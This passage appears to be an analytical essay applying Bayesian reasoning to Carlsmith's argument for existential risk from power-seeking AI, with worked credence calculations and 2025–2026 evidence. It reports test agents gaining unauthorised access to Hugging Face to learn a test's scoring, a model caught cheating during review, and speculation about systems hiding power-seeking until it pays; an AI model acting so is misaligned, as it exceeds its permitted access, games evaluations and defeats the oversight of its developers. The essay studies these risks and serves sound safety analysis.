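Lakatos would have objected to the use of probabilities. Hartmann (2024), who considers present-day Bayesianism a progressive programme in the methodology of science, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. Lakatos also allowed a scientist to defend a theory that she thinks is probably false, while Dorling held that a theory could survive a refutation of this kind only if its probability started well above one half and no plausible rival explained the result. Dorling wrote that his 1979 paper was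 "intended to attack, not to defend" the casual treatment of refutations by Lakatos and others. Credences also don't determine what people should work on. *The Duhem Problem* notes that James Clerk Maxwell kept developing his theories when he knew that tests had gone against them.

Mayo is right that a calculation of this kind can't be used to locate an error without some independent reason to trust the inputs. But her objection doesn't refute the smaller point that matters for Carlsmith's argument, which is that a central claim can remain almost as probable after a failed prediction even when nobody is protecting it. Its survival therefore does not by itself show that there is a hard core.

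### An invented case

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.80 in a core claim, C, that a certain kind of AI system tends to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. She has a credence of 0.50 in an auxiliary hypothesis, A, that present tests would reveal such a tendency. She treats C and A as independent.

Before anyone runs the tests, she writes down the probability that they will find no sign of power-seeking. She puts it at 0.10 if C and A are both true, 0.90 if C is true but the tests are inadequate, and 0.95 if C is false, which leaves a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tests then find no sign of power-seeking.

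| Case | Credence before | Probability of no sign | Product | Credence after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C true, A true | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.07 |
| C true, A false | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.61 |
| C false, A true | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| C false, A false | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.16 |

Her credence in the core claim, C, falls by about 15%, from 0.80 to 0.68, while her credence in the auxiliary, A, falls by more than half, from 0.50 to 0.23. No rule in favour of C is needed to produce this difference. With these credences, she is correct to say "the tests probably weren't good enough", though an onlooker might accuse her of making excuses.

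C still loses far more than Newtonian theory did in Dorling's example. The likelihood ratio of C to its denial is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. In the lunar case it was 0.97, because the observation was nearly as hard to explain if Newtonian theory was false as if it was true. But people who reject C can easily explain why tests for power-seeking find nothing, since they expected that result.

If the researcher repeats the same tests and again finds nothing, C falls only from 0.68 to about 0.64, because she already suspects that these tests can't detect the problem. After ten such failures it would still be at about 0.54. Each update is proportionate, but together they gradually make C less sensitive to this source of evidence. If she instead uses four quite different kinds of test, each with its own auxiliary at 0.50 and the same likelihoods, and all of them find nothing, C falls to 0.68,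 0.53, 0.37 and then 0.23. She can't protect the claim for long by making a new excuse for each new test, unless she raises the probability of the excuses after seeing the results.

### Fixing the likelihoods in advance

Suppose that after the first tests find nothing, she decides that even good tests would probably have missed the tendency, and changes the 0.10 in the first row to 0.90. Her credence in C now falls only to 0.79. The new figures are as coherent as the old ones, and someone who saw only the finished calculation could not tell that she had changed them to protect C.

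Comparing how she would have responded to each possible result does reveal the change. By her original figures, the tests had a 41% chance of finding a sign, which would have raised C to 0.98, and a 59% chance of finding none, which should have lowered C to 0.68. Weighted by these chances, the two possible credences average 0.80, which is where she started. Bayes' rule always produces this balance. If she would have accepted the rise to 0.98 but allows a fall only to 0.79, the average is 0.87. She could then expect, before seeing any result, that the tests would on average make her more confident, and if she had good reason to expect that, she should have been more confident already.

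The difference between proportionate blame and a protective decision is when she fixed the likelihoods. The auxiliary hypothesis can legitimately lose most of its credence if she fixed them before the evidence came in. But if she chose them afterwards, nobody can tell a reasonable defence of C from a rule of never giving it up.

She may still learn something afterwards that justifies a change. If it turns out that a technician ran the tests on the wrong system, she should revise the probability that they would find nothing. Her reason doesn't depend on the result, so she would have had to make the same revision if the tests had found a sign. The curator could defend herself in the same way by showing that the pigment appears only in the restored parts of the painting.

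The researcher could fix her figures early and still choose cautious ones. If she had started with a credence of 0.05 in A instead of 0.50, the same result would have lowered her credence in C only from 0.80 to 0.78. That lower figure might be her honest opinion of the tests. But she would have told everyone in advance that she didn't expect to learn much from them, so she could hardly boast later that C had survived. C would be insulated from those tests, and readers could see this before the results came in.

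When people already have the evidence, the best substitute for recording their estimates beforehand is Dorling's own practice. He tried to choose the most plausible figures "without initial prejudice" about what they would show, then checked whether moderate changes to them altered the conclusion. This is weaker than a record made beforehand, because someone who knows the result can't be sure it hasn't influenced her estimates.

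Carlsmith's six credences are starting figures, like the 0.80 in the invented case, and a starting figure does not show how far a given discovery should move it. To judge his revisions by this standard, someone would have to estimate, for each premise and before the findings arrive, how probable those findings are if the premise is true and if it is false.

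## Which of the six premises can be tested on its own?

Researchers can test two of Carlsmith's premises much as they test other forecasts. New evidence arrives every few months about whether people will be able to build APS systems and whether they will have strong reasons to, and this evidence doesn't depend on a disaster. The other four premises are harder to test. Researchers have plenty of evidence about how difficult alignment is but no agreed way to measure that difficulty. Only a disaster could directly confirm the premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment. The last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a judgement about what is valuable.

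### Feasibility

A developer could prove the feasibility premise true in any year by building an APS system, but nobody can prove it false before the end of 2070. Until then, the main evidence against it would be a long slowdown in AI progress.

The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, many of them in software, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes about half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), estimates that the longest horizons doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. If they had been right,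 models might have managed eight-hour tasks by August. Progress sped up less than that, and he revised his forecasts.

Early in 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which anyone can check. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That rate is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun.

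The evidence is weaker that these gains extend to work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also reports that the recent speed-up is mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

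Carlsmith's list of abilities that bring real power includes scientific research and political strategy, where nobody can check an answer quickly. But the list also includes hacking, and a system needs only some of the listed abilities, so it could meet his condition for advanced capability while remaining poor at choosing a research direction.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. It saw no major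 obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify much of the study, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

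Sceptics dispute how much the benchmarks show. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. In the OpenAI data, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, criticised an earlier version of the chart for using a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar, and objected that nobody has comparable data for 95% or 99%.

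Both criticisms are serious for anyone who expects APS systems by 2028, but they matter much less for a forecast that runs to 2070. Even if horizons doubled only every two years from now on, they would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in a little over eleven years. The better reason for doubt is that models might never acquire the judgement that these tasks don't measure.

A plateau would count against feasibility, but observers would first have to agree that there was one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so claims that AI is "hitting the wall" are hard to establish. Tests are also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist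 work and could easily cost more than $1 million. If researchers stop paying for harder tests, scores on the old ones will level off near the maximum even while the models improve.

Suppose everyone agrees that progress stopped from 2027 to 2032. A reader might think such a plateau has a probability of 0.3 if APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and 0.8 if they won't. Her credence in the premise should then fall from Carlsmith's 0.65 to 0.41, and the total from 5.1% to 3.2%. The 0.3 and 0.8 are invented, but they show that evidence can change her credence in the premise, even though it would take a long time to fall close to zero. The actual evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the premise. Raising the credence to 0.9, with the others unchanged, gives a total of 7.1%.

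### Incentives

We can test the incentives premise by looking at what companies buy and build. Carlsmith's 80% would look too high if narrow tools, or collections of them, did the same work as planning agents at a lower cost, and too low if companies kept replacing such tools with agents that pursue a goal over days or weeks.

Companies were still hesitant to hand control to AI in 2026. In May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade American companies to do so. Infobae reports that even Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants. METR, however, saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence,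 because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

Hesitation of this kind is weak evidence against the premise. Carlsmith asks about incentives once APS systems are feasible, whereas these companies are judging today's less reliable agents. A manager who doesn't trust a current agent with the accounts may still strongly want one that can be trusted. A fairer test would compare agents with narrower tools that are equally reliable. It would also have to classify products by how they work, since a product sold as an "agent" may follow a fixed script and a model sold as a chatbot may plan.

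Developers' choices about what to build are better evidence. They have trained models to carry out longer and longer tasks, and it is hard to see how a system could do a week's work without something like a plan. This isn't conclusive, given Carlsmith's warning about such inferences, and it provides little evidence about strategic awareness. Still, the premise seems somewhat more likely than it did in 2021. Since Carlsmith's credence was already 80%, even complete certainty would increase his overall estimate by only a quarter.

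### Alignment

Carlsmith's phrase "much harder" has no unit. If safe APS systems cost 30% more than dangerous ones and take an extra year to build, one reader may call that much harder and another may not, even though they agree on the facts.

Carlsmith mentions a quantity that could serve as a unit, the "alignment tax", which is the extra resources spent or capability lost in making a system safe. Forecasters could agree, for example, to call the premise true if the tax exceeded half the cost of the unsafe system. They would still need a rule for deciding when a dangerous system is "superficially attractive", and they would be judging a narrower claim than Carlsmith's. But if they agreed on such a rule, they could at least find out whose forecast was right.

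In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, written before the incidents of 2026, Hadshar (2023) divided the question into parts. She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system achieves the goal as written but not as intended, like the boat that circled for points. A database listed more than 70 cases, some of which had harmed people. For example, one American healthcare system used patients' expected costs to estimate how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses.

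The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Hadshar found examples only in demonstrations, and researchers could not tell whether the systems had learned a wrong goal or just a bad habit. For power-seeking, she found strong theoretical arguments but no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. She called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

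Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Several said that experiments and observed cases were only a small part of why they were concerned. One agreed that details of what current systems can do weren't very important to their view. People who are concerned mainly for theoretical reasons will be slow to change their minds when observations go against their view.

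A common explanation for why nobody had seen real power-seeking was that the systems of the time were not yet capable enough or did not pursue goals consistently enough. In Lakatos's terms, this is an auxiliary hypothesis that protects the premise from a lack of evidence. It can still be tested, because if it is right, examples should appear as systems improve. If highly capable agents had worked for years without showing any such tendency, the explanation would have become hard to believe.

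In 2026 several AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. The best-known case came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the test was scored. The case resembles Carlsmith's example of a power-grid system that breaks into other computers to do its calculations better, because the agents gained unauthorised access as a means to another end.

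The intrusion may not be a clear case of the power-seeking that Carlsmith describes. OpenAI had set the agents a task that called for hacking, so the intrusion was partly a matter of choosing the wrong target. Learning how a test is scored also falls well short of seeking lasting control. People who think alignment will be manageable expect early failures too, followed by repairs. A reader might judge such incidents 1.5 times as probable if the alignment premise is true as if it is false. That likelihood ratio would raise Carlsmith's estimate for that premise from 0.40 to 0.50, and the total to 6.4%.

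Successful corrections would be evidence for the other side. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a review of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. Using an AI system to read the model's reasoning, METR caught it cheating many times and concluded that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review succeeded in detecting misbehaviour, which developers have to do before they can correct it. METR added that the method would need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

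A correction is convincing only if it lasts. Carlsmith points out that if developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. They would need to show that the improvement holds in situations they did not train for, and that it carries over to more capable models without becoming much more expensive. Several generations of such results should push the credence well below 0.40. If each generation brings back the old faults in subtler forms, the credence should rise. Every major release adds evidence, but so far it doesn't amount to a record of lasting repairs, so the incidents of 2026 justify a modest increase.

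### High-impact failures

No known failure of an AI system has caused anywhere near $1 trillion in damage. This hardly lowers Carlsmith's 65% estimate, which assumes the first three premises are true. Until they are, the absence of such damage is about as likely whether this premise is true or false.

The same record would be much stronger evidence later. Suppose the first three premises come true, people deploy APS systems widely, and ten years pass without a failure on this scale. The chance of those ten years passing without one might be 0.4 if such a failure will happen by 2070, and it is 1 if none will. The credence should then drop from 0.65 to 0.43. Steadily growing losses from smaller failures would raise the credence well before those losses reached a trillion dollars.

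The figure of 0.4 depends on how openly the systems would fail. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not developers have solved the problem, because more capable systems can better predict what people will notice and stop. A deployed system might behave well for years because an open attempt to gain power isn't yet worth the risk. Someone who holds this view can explain a decade without warning shots as concealment. If good behavior is to count against the premise, she should decide beforehand what would distinguish safe systems from ones that are hiding something. Tools for examining a system's internal workings might do this, if they had already exposed hidden aims in systems that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

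Carlsmith quotes the opposite argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. The intrusion of July 2026 gives him some support, because Hugging Face noticed it within days and the damage was tiny compared with what this premise describes. The intrusion also shows that at least some of today's systems still fail in ways people can see.

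Developers and evaluators use thresholds for dangerous capabilities to try to anticipate large failures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's assessment of the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. That finding concerns automated research, so it is better evidence of how fast capabilities may grow than of how much damage a failure would do.

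### Disempowerment

Nobody could observe the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans until it was too late to use the result. Even a temporary loss of control wouldn't settle the question, since the premise requires that people never recover. Anyone estimating the premise's probability has to rely on indirect evidence about how easily an AI system could gain lasting power and how well people respond to smaller failures.

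Several of the means that Carlsmith thinks such a system might use depend on conditions that people can monitor. More robots and automated laboratories give such a system more to control, while better computer security gives it less. The credence depends on the balance between attack and defence, so it would fall after a run of contained attacks by increasingly capable systems and rise if defenders could no longer remove a system once it had spread.

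The response to the 2026 incidents gives some evidence on the second question. OpenAI paused part of its training. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry on 12 September to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

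METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, but the measured speed-up began in October 2025, so most of it came before Amodei's appeal. The redactions in METR's study are better evidence of how competition gets in the way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. If he is right, disclosing information about one risk can make another worse.

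Carlsmith had already argued that warnings might not be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some will carry on because they think the risk is small or are willing to take it. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. A pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident is weak evidence that companies would stop for years at great expense. Binding rules that survived commercial pressure would be much stronger evidence. The pauses might justify lowering the 40% by a few percentage points.

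### Catastrophe

Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Part of this claim is empirical. If advanced AI systems turned out to be conscious, to lead good lives, or to share many human values without anyone intending it, a future under their control might be less bad than he expects. Researchers could learn more about the values of AI systems by studying the ones they build. But he thinks people have very little idea how to identify which artificial systems deserve moral concern, so for now the question of consciousness can hardly be tested.

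The rest is a value judgement. One person may think a flourishing civilisation of artificial minds would be as good as a human one, while another may think it would be a disaster for humans to lose control of their future without having chosen to, however happy their successors are. They could agree about everything that will happen and still give this premise very different credences, so no observation would settle their dispute.

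The definition of an existential catastrophe also affects the answer. Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. He notes that if "value" here means expected value, then just learning that the universe is smaller than people thought could count as a catastrophe. He leaves such puzzles open and invites readers to use their own definitions. A reader who gave 50% to the last premise, that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, would have a total of 2.7% while agreeing with him about technology, companies and governments.

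### What happens to the total if the premises come true

The conditional credences limit how far anyone can test the premises separately. For example, nobody can directly check the 40% credence in the alignment premise until APS systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them. Evidence from current systems bears on it only given the auxiliary hypothesis that APS systems will resemble current ones in the relevant ways.

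The table shows how the estimate would change if people learned, one at a time, that the premises were true, while his other credences kept their 2021 values. The middle column gives the probability, by his figures, that all the premises listed are true.

| Premises known to be true | Probability of getting this far | Risk of catastrophe at that point |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 5.1% |
| Feasibility | 65% | 7.9% |
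| Feasibility and incentives | 52% | 9.9% |
| The first two and alignment | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| The first three and high-impact failures | 13.5% | 38% |
| The first four and disempowerment | 5.4% | 95% |

The two premises that are easiest to test make the least difference. Confirming both would almost double the total probability. Confirming the alignment premise next would multiply it by two and a half, but there is no agreed way to measure that premise. The last large increase, from 38% to 95%, would come from confirming that the event people most want to avoid had happened.

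Each possible rise in the risk estimate is balanced by a possible fall. Suppose people know that APS systems are feasible and in demand, and then learn whether alignment is much harder. By Carlsmith's figures, there is a 40% chance that the risk rises to 24.7% and a 60% chance that the risk by this route falls to zero. The weighted average is 9.9%, the same as their estimate before they learned the answer. For the same reason, multiplying the two percentages in any row of the table gives 5.1%.

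The middle column also shows how little of the argument anyone is likely to test directly. By Carlsmith's figures, the conditions for testing the premise about high-impact failures have about a one-in-five chance of ever holding, and those for testing the catastrophe premise have about a one-in-twenty chance. If APS systems never become feasible, nobody will find out whether his credence that they would be hard to align was wrong.

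In practice, the other credences would change too. Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time in which to make progress on alignment. If a company built an APS system in 2028, researchers would have had only seven of those years, which would be a reason to raise the credence in the alignment premise as well. If the first APS system appeared in 2065, that would also confirm the feasibility premise, but it would leave only five years for the later premises to come true by 2070. A full revision therefore requires knowing when the first APS system appeared as well as that the feasibility premise is true.

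### When one event affects several premises

The intrusion into Hugging Face is relevant to more than the alignment premise. OpenAI's pause afterwards suggests that companies may respond to warnings, which is a reason to lower the credences in high-impact failures and disempowerment. This at least partly offsets the increase in the total probability that the intrusion itself would support.

A reader who starts with Carlsmith's figures might raise the alignment premise from 0.40 to 0.50 because of the intrusion. If the pauses impress her, she might also lower high-impact failures from 0.65 to 0.55 and disempowerment from 0.40 to 0.35. Her total would fall from 5.1% to 4.8%. A second reader might start with the same figures and make the same change to alignment, but think the pauses were too short to mean much and lower the other two only to 0.63 and 0.39. His total would rise to 6.1%.

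Neither reader has made an arithmetic mistake, and both could be reasonable. But someone who wanted to keep the total near 5% could also choose changes that cancel out, and no one could tell from the total alone. Readers need to see the change to each premise and the reason for it.

### Carlsmith's answer in 2023

In June 2023, an interviewer on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* raised the possibility that AI might cross some threshold of capability and cause a global disaster without a series of smaller accidents first. The interviewer asked whether this makes it hard to find evidence either way, and hard to debunk the idea of AI risk. Carlsmith replied, "I think it does."

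He then distinguished two versions of the story. In the first, everything looks fine until the last moment, whether the outcome will be good or bad. He conceded that this version leaves people almost nothing to learn from, but thought it would be surprising if no evidence appeared beforehand. In the second, which he found more likely, people would see that they didn't understand their systems and that the systems behaved badly, and some would continue anyway.

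He did not expect the warnings to come as a steadily rising death toll, because a system able to kill a million people but not everyone would have to fall within a narrow range of capability and also misjudge its chances. If that is right, there may be few intermediate disasters to provide evidence about the disempowerment premise. This view is in slight tension with his 2021 report, in which he stressed the large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human control. The two views are compatible, since a failure can be very expensive without killing many people. But anyone who thinks the range is narrow has some reason to give the disempowerment premise more than 40%.

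Carlsmith's most useful suggestion was to look at the reasons for hope. Researchers might make good progress on alignment, companies might be unwilling to deploy dangerous systems, or people might slow down. He said each of these hopes leads to predictions about what people should see. If the hoped-for events keep failing to happen, people should become more worried, though he agreed that things could also turn out "more rosy". These hopes closely match his reasons for doubting the alignment, high-impact failure and disempowerment premises, so checking the predictions is a way to test those premises, which are the hardest to observe directly.

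He was less willing to take comfort from the record so far. When the interviewer asked whether a series of more capable but harmless models should reassure people, Carlsmith said he was not making that update, because nobody had claimed that those models would destroy the world. This is defensible, since worried people and sceptics both expected the models of 2023 to be harmless, and their harmlessness was therefore little evidence for either view. But he did count the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had made to users earlier that year as a mildly disturbing sign, though he thought they were closer to play-acting than to the pursuit of a goal. If strange behaviour by a chatbot is some evidence for the risk, then good behaviour in the same conditions must be some evidence against it, though perhaps much less.

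Carlsmith named kinds of evidence that would lower his estimate but gave no likelihoods for them, so readers can't tell from his answer whether the intrusion and the pauses of 2026 should have raised or lowered that estimate.

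## What has moved Carlsmith's estimate, and what has not?

Soon after Carlsmith published his report, he decided that 5% was too low, and in May 2022 he announced a figure above 10% without citing any particular discovery. In 2023 a group of experienced forecasters worked through his six premises and arrived at about 1%. He had reason to respect them, and their estimate was about a tenth of his, but he changed his mind only a little.

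### A total that didn't fit

Carlsmith explained the increase in a 2023 essay. His report had estimated a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems become feasible. In that case, he should on average expect to be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. But when he imagined facing possibly billions of machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

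Carlsmith found the mistake by comparing his total with how worried he expected to be, rather than by going back through the premises. The total was too low, so he raised it. His credences in the premises then had to change, since six credences that multiply to 5% can't also multiply to 10%.

The essay's arithmetic is a little loose. It treats 65% as Carlsmith's credence that people would build APS systems, but that was his credence that they would be *able* to. If strong incentives are a rough sign that people will build what they can, the implied risk once the systems exist is 9.9%, or slightly higher with his allowance for catastrophes by other routes. The gap he noticed was therefore somewhat smaller than he suggested, but closing it still took a large change. With feasibility left at 65%, a total risk of 10% requires a risk of at least 15% if APS systems become feasible, and so less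 than 85% confidence in a good outcome.

Carlsmith attributed his original error to a gap between his explicit beliefs and his gut feelings. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet he felt surprised when he first used the newer ones. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because the frightening case doesn't feel real yet, she may give it only a 20% chance, which lowers her estimate to 18%. If the model arrives and she feels how smart it is, her estimate will jump to 50%.

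She could lose money this way. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Today she agrees to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. She thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so she expects to gain $10. But when GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 and has to sell it for $20 less than that.

Reasoning backwards from a total is legitimate. A woman might estimate that her rent, food and travel add up to £1,500 a month, then see from her bank statement that she spends £2,000 on them. She should conclude that at least one estimate is too low, even if she doesn't yet know which, because the bank's figure is more reliable than hers.

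Carlsmith had no independent figure to check his total against, so he checked it against a forecast of his own fear. He defends this by arguing that his future self will have seen more than he has, though he calls this a judgement call. But someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane shouldn't raise her estimate today. Carlsmith also accepts that if he meets very advanced systems and finds them less alarming than he expected, he should conclude that he used to worry too much.

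This defence has a weakness. In 2022 Carlsmith could only guess how he would feel once he was better informed, and that guess could draw only on what he already knew. It may still have been a better guess than the product of six probabilities he was unsure of, but nobody had checked it against anything.

### Which premises changed?

When Carlsmith added the new total to his report in May 2022, he left the six credences at their 2021 values. The 2023 essay didn't replace them either. In March 2023, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* announced an abridgement for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* and quoted its conclusion. There he again puts the risk above 10% and describes the steps in words. He thinks it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents will become feasible in his lifetime, and expects strong incentives to build them.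 He finds it "quite plausible" that people will struggle to stop them seeking power, and plausible that people will deploy them anyway and fail to contain the result. These phrases are about as consistent with the old credences as with higher ones.

A comparison of forecasts by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, credits Carlsmith with a probability of about 14% for an AI catastrophe by 2070. A footnote shows that they multiplied his first four credences from 2021, which gives 13.5%, so the figure isn't a revision of his estimate. They also compared the result with forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, whereas his fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage and no particular number of deaths.

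In November 2025, Carlsmith gave a vaguer number but more information about his reasons. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained his decision to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He gave a "double-digit" probability, which could mean anything from 10% to 99%, that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. He set no date, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with an estimate for 2070.

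Carlsmith added that he had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligent systems, and that the work had made him more pessimistic. In his summary, people must either get lucky and find that the problem doesn't need much new science, or get weaker AI systems to solve it. Those systems might make mistakes that people can't detect, or work against the people relying on them. This is a reason to raise the probability of the alignment premise in particular, and it came from studying the problem rather than from imagining his own reaction. But it came three years after the revision, so it can't explain that change.

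The total alone says little about what he changed in 2022. The table starts each time from the credences of 2021.

| Change | New total |
|---|---:|
| Feasibility from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| High-impact failures from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Alignment from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Disempowerment from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Each of the first five multiplied by 1.15 | 10.3% |

In the last row, the five credences rise from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to roughly 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. Someone could make these adjustments without a dramatic change of mind, and they would double their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

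Still, the rapid progress of AI can't explain the revision through feasibility and incentives alone, the two premises it affects most directly. Complete certainty about both would raise the total only to 9.9%, and certainty about the final premise as well would raise it to 10.4%. Carlsmith was far from certain about feasibility in 2023, when he called it more likely than not. Even if his new total includes a point or two for other routes, he has almost certainly become more pessimistic about alignment, high-impact failures or disempowerment.

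It matters which of the later premises Carlsmith changed. If one person doubles his alignment credence and another doubles his disempowerment credence, both reach a total of 10.3%. But if they then learn that the first three premises are true, the first should put the risk at about 25% and the second at about 49%. A reader who knows only that each of them said "over 10%" can't tell how either should respond to the news, and has no grounds to object if they respond differently.

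### How much may worry grow?

In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith set out rules for judging revisions like his own. They rest on the principle, illustrated by the invented case of the AI tests, that a person's possible future credences must average out to her present one. He inferred that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that her credence in something will double.

To see why, let *p* be her credence now and *d* the chance that it will at least double. The cases in which it doubles contribute at least *d* × 2*p* to the average. The other cases can't contribute less than zero. Since the average must equal *p*,

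*d* × 2*p* ≤ *p*, and so *d* ≤ 1/2.

By the same argument, the chance of a tenfold rise is at most one in ten. The limits also apply to the chance that her credence *ever* rises that far, because she can take the average at the moment it first does.

The chance can be exactly one half only if every other outcome takes her credence to zero. Suppose she is at 5% and can't imagine any evidence that would bring her below 3%. Her chance of reaching 10% is then at most two in seven, or about 29%. So if people think their credence can't fall far, the chance that it will double must be less than one half.

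The rule applies to sceptics as well. One of Carlsmith's examples is a person who puts the risk below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and knows that this would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

A person can still become more worried over time, and can even expect to. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are travelling down a river by boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. If there is, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You are also 80% confident that you will find no sign at the one-mile point, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You can predict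 this increase, but you can't add it to your estimate in advance, because there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your risk will drop to zero.

A person may think that advanced AI systems will probably arrive, that they will probably be safe, and that good evidence of their safety will come late. She should then expect to grow more worried with each year that passes without a long halt in AI progress, and to relax only once that evidence arrives. This holds only if she gets no earlier clues about how great the danger is. Carlsmith thinks some dangers may give no such clues but that others should. Where there are clues, he says, a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time, and should treat steadily growing worry as a warning that her estimates may be wrong.

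The river example can't justify Carlsmith's own revision. Passing the sign means learning that APS systems are feasible, which nobody had learned by May 2022. Even if they had, and had confirmed the incentives too, his estimate would have risen only to just under 10%. A higher estimate required either new evidence about the size of the waterfall or a mistake in his original figures.

Carlsmith leaned towards thinking his 2021 estimate had been a mistake. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that the estimate was less than 50% likely to double, and he wondered whether he had seen enough worrying evidence since then to justify doubling it. He wrote that perhaps he had, but that perhaps he had just been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops" and move on. He warned people not to keep a poor estimate just to make their past selves look consistent.

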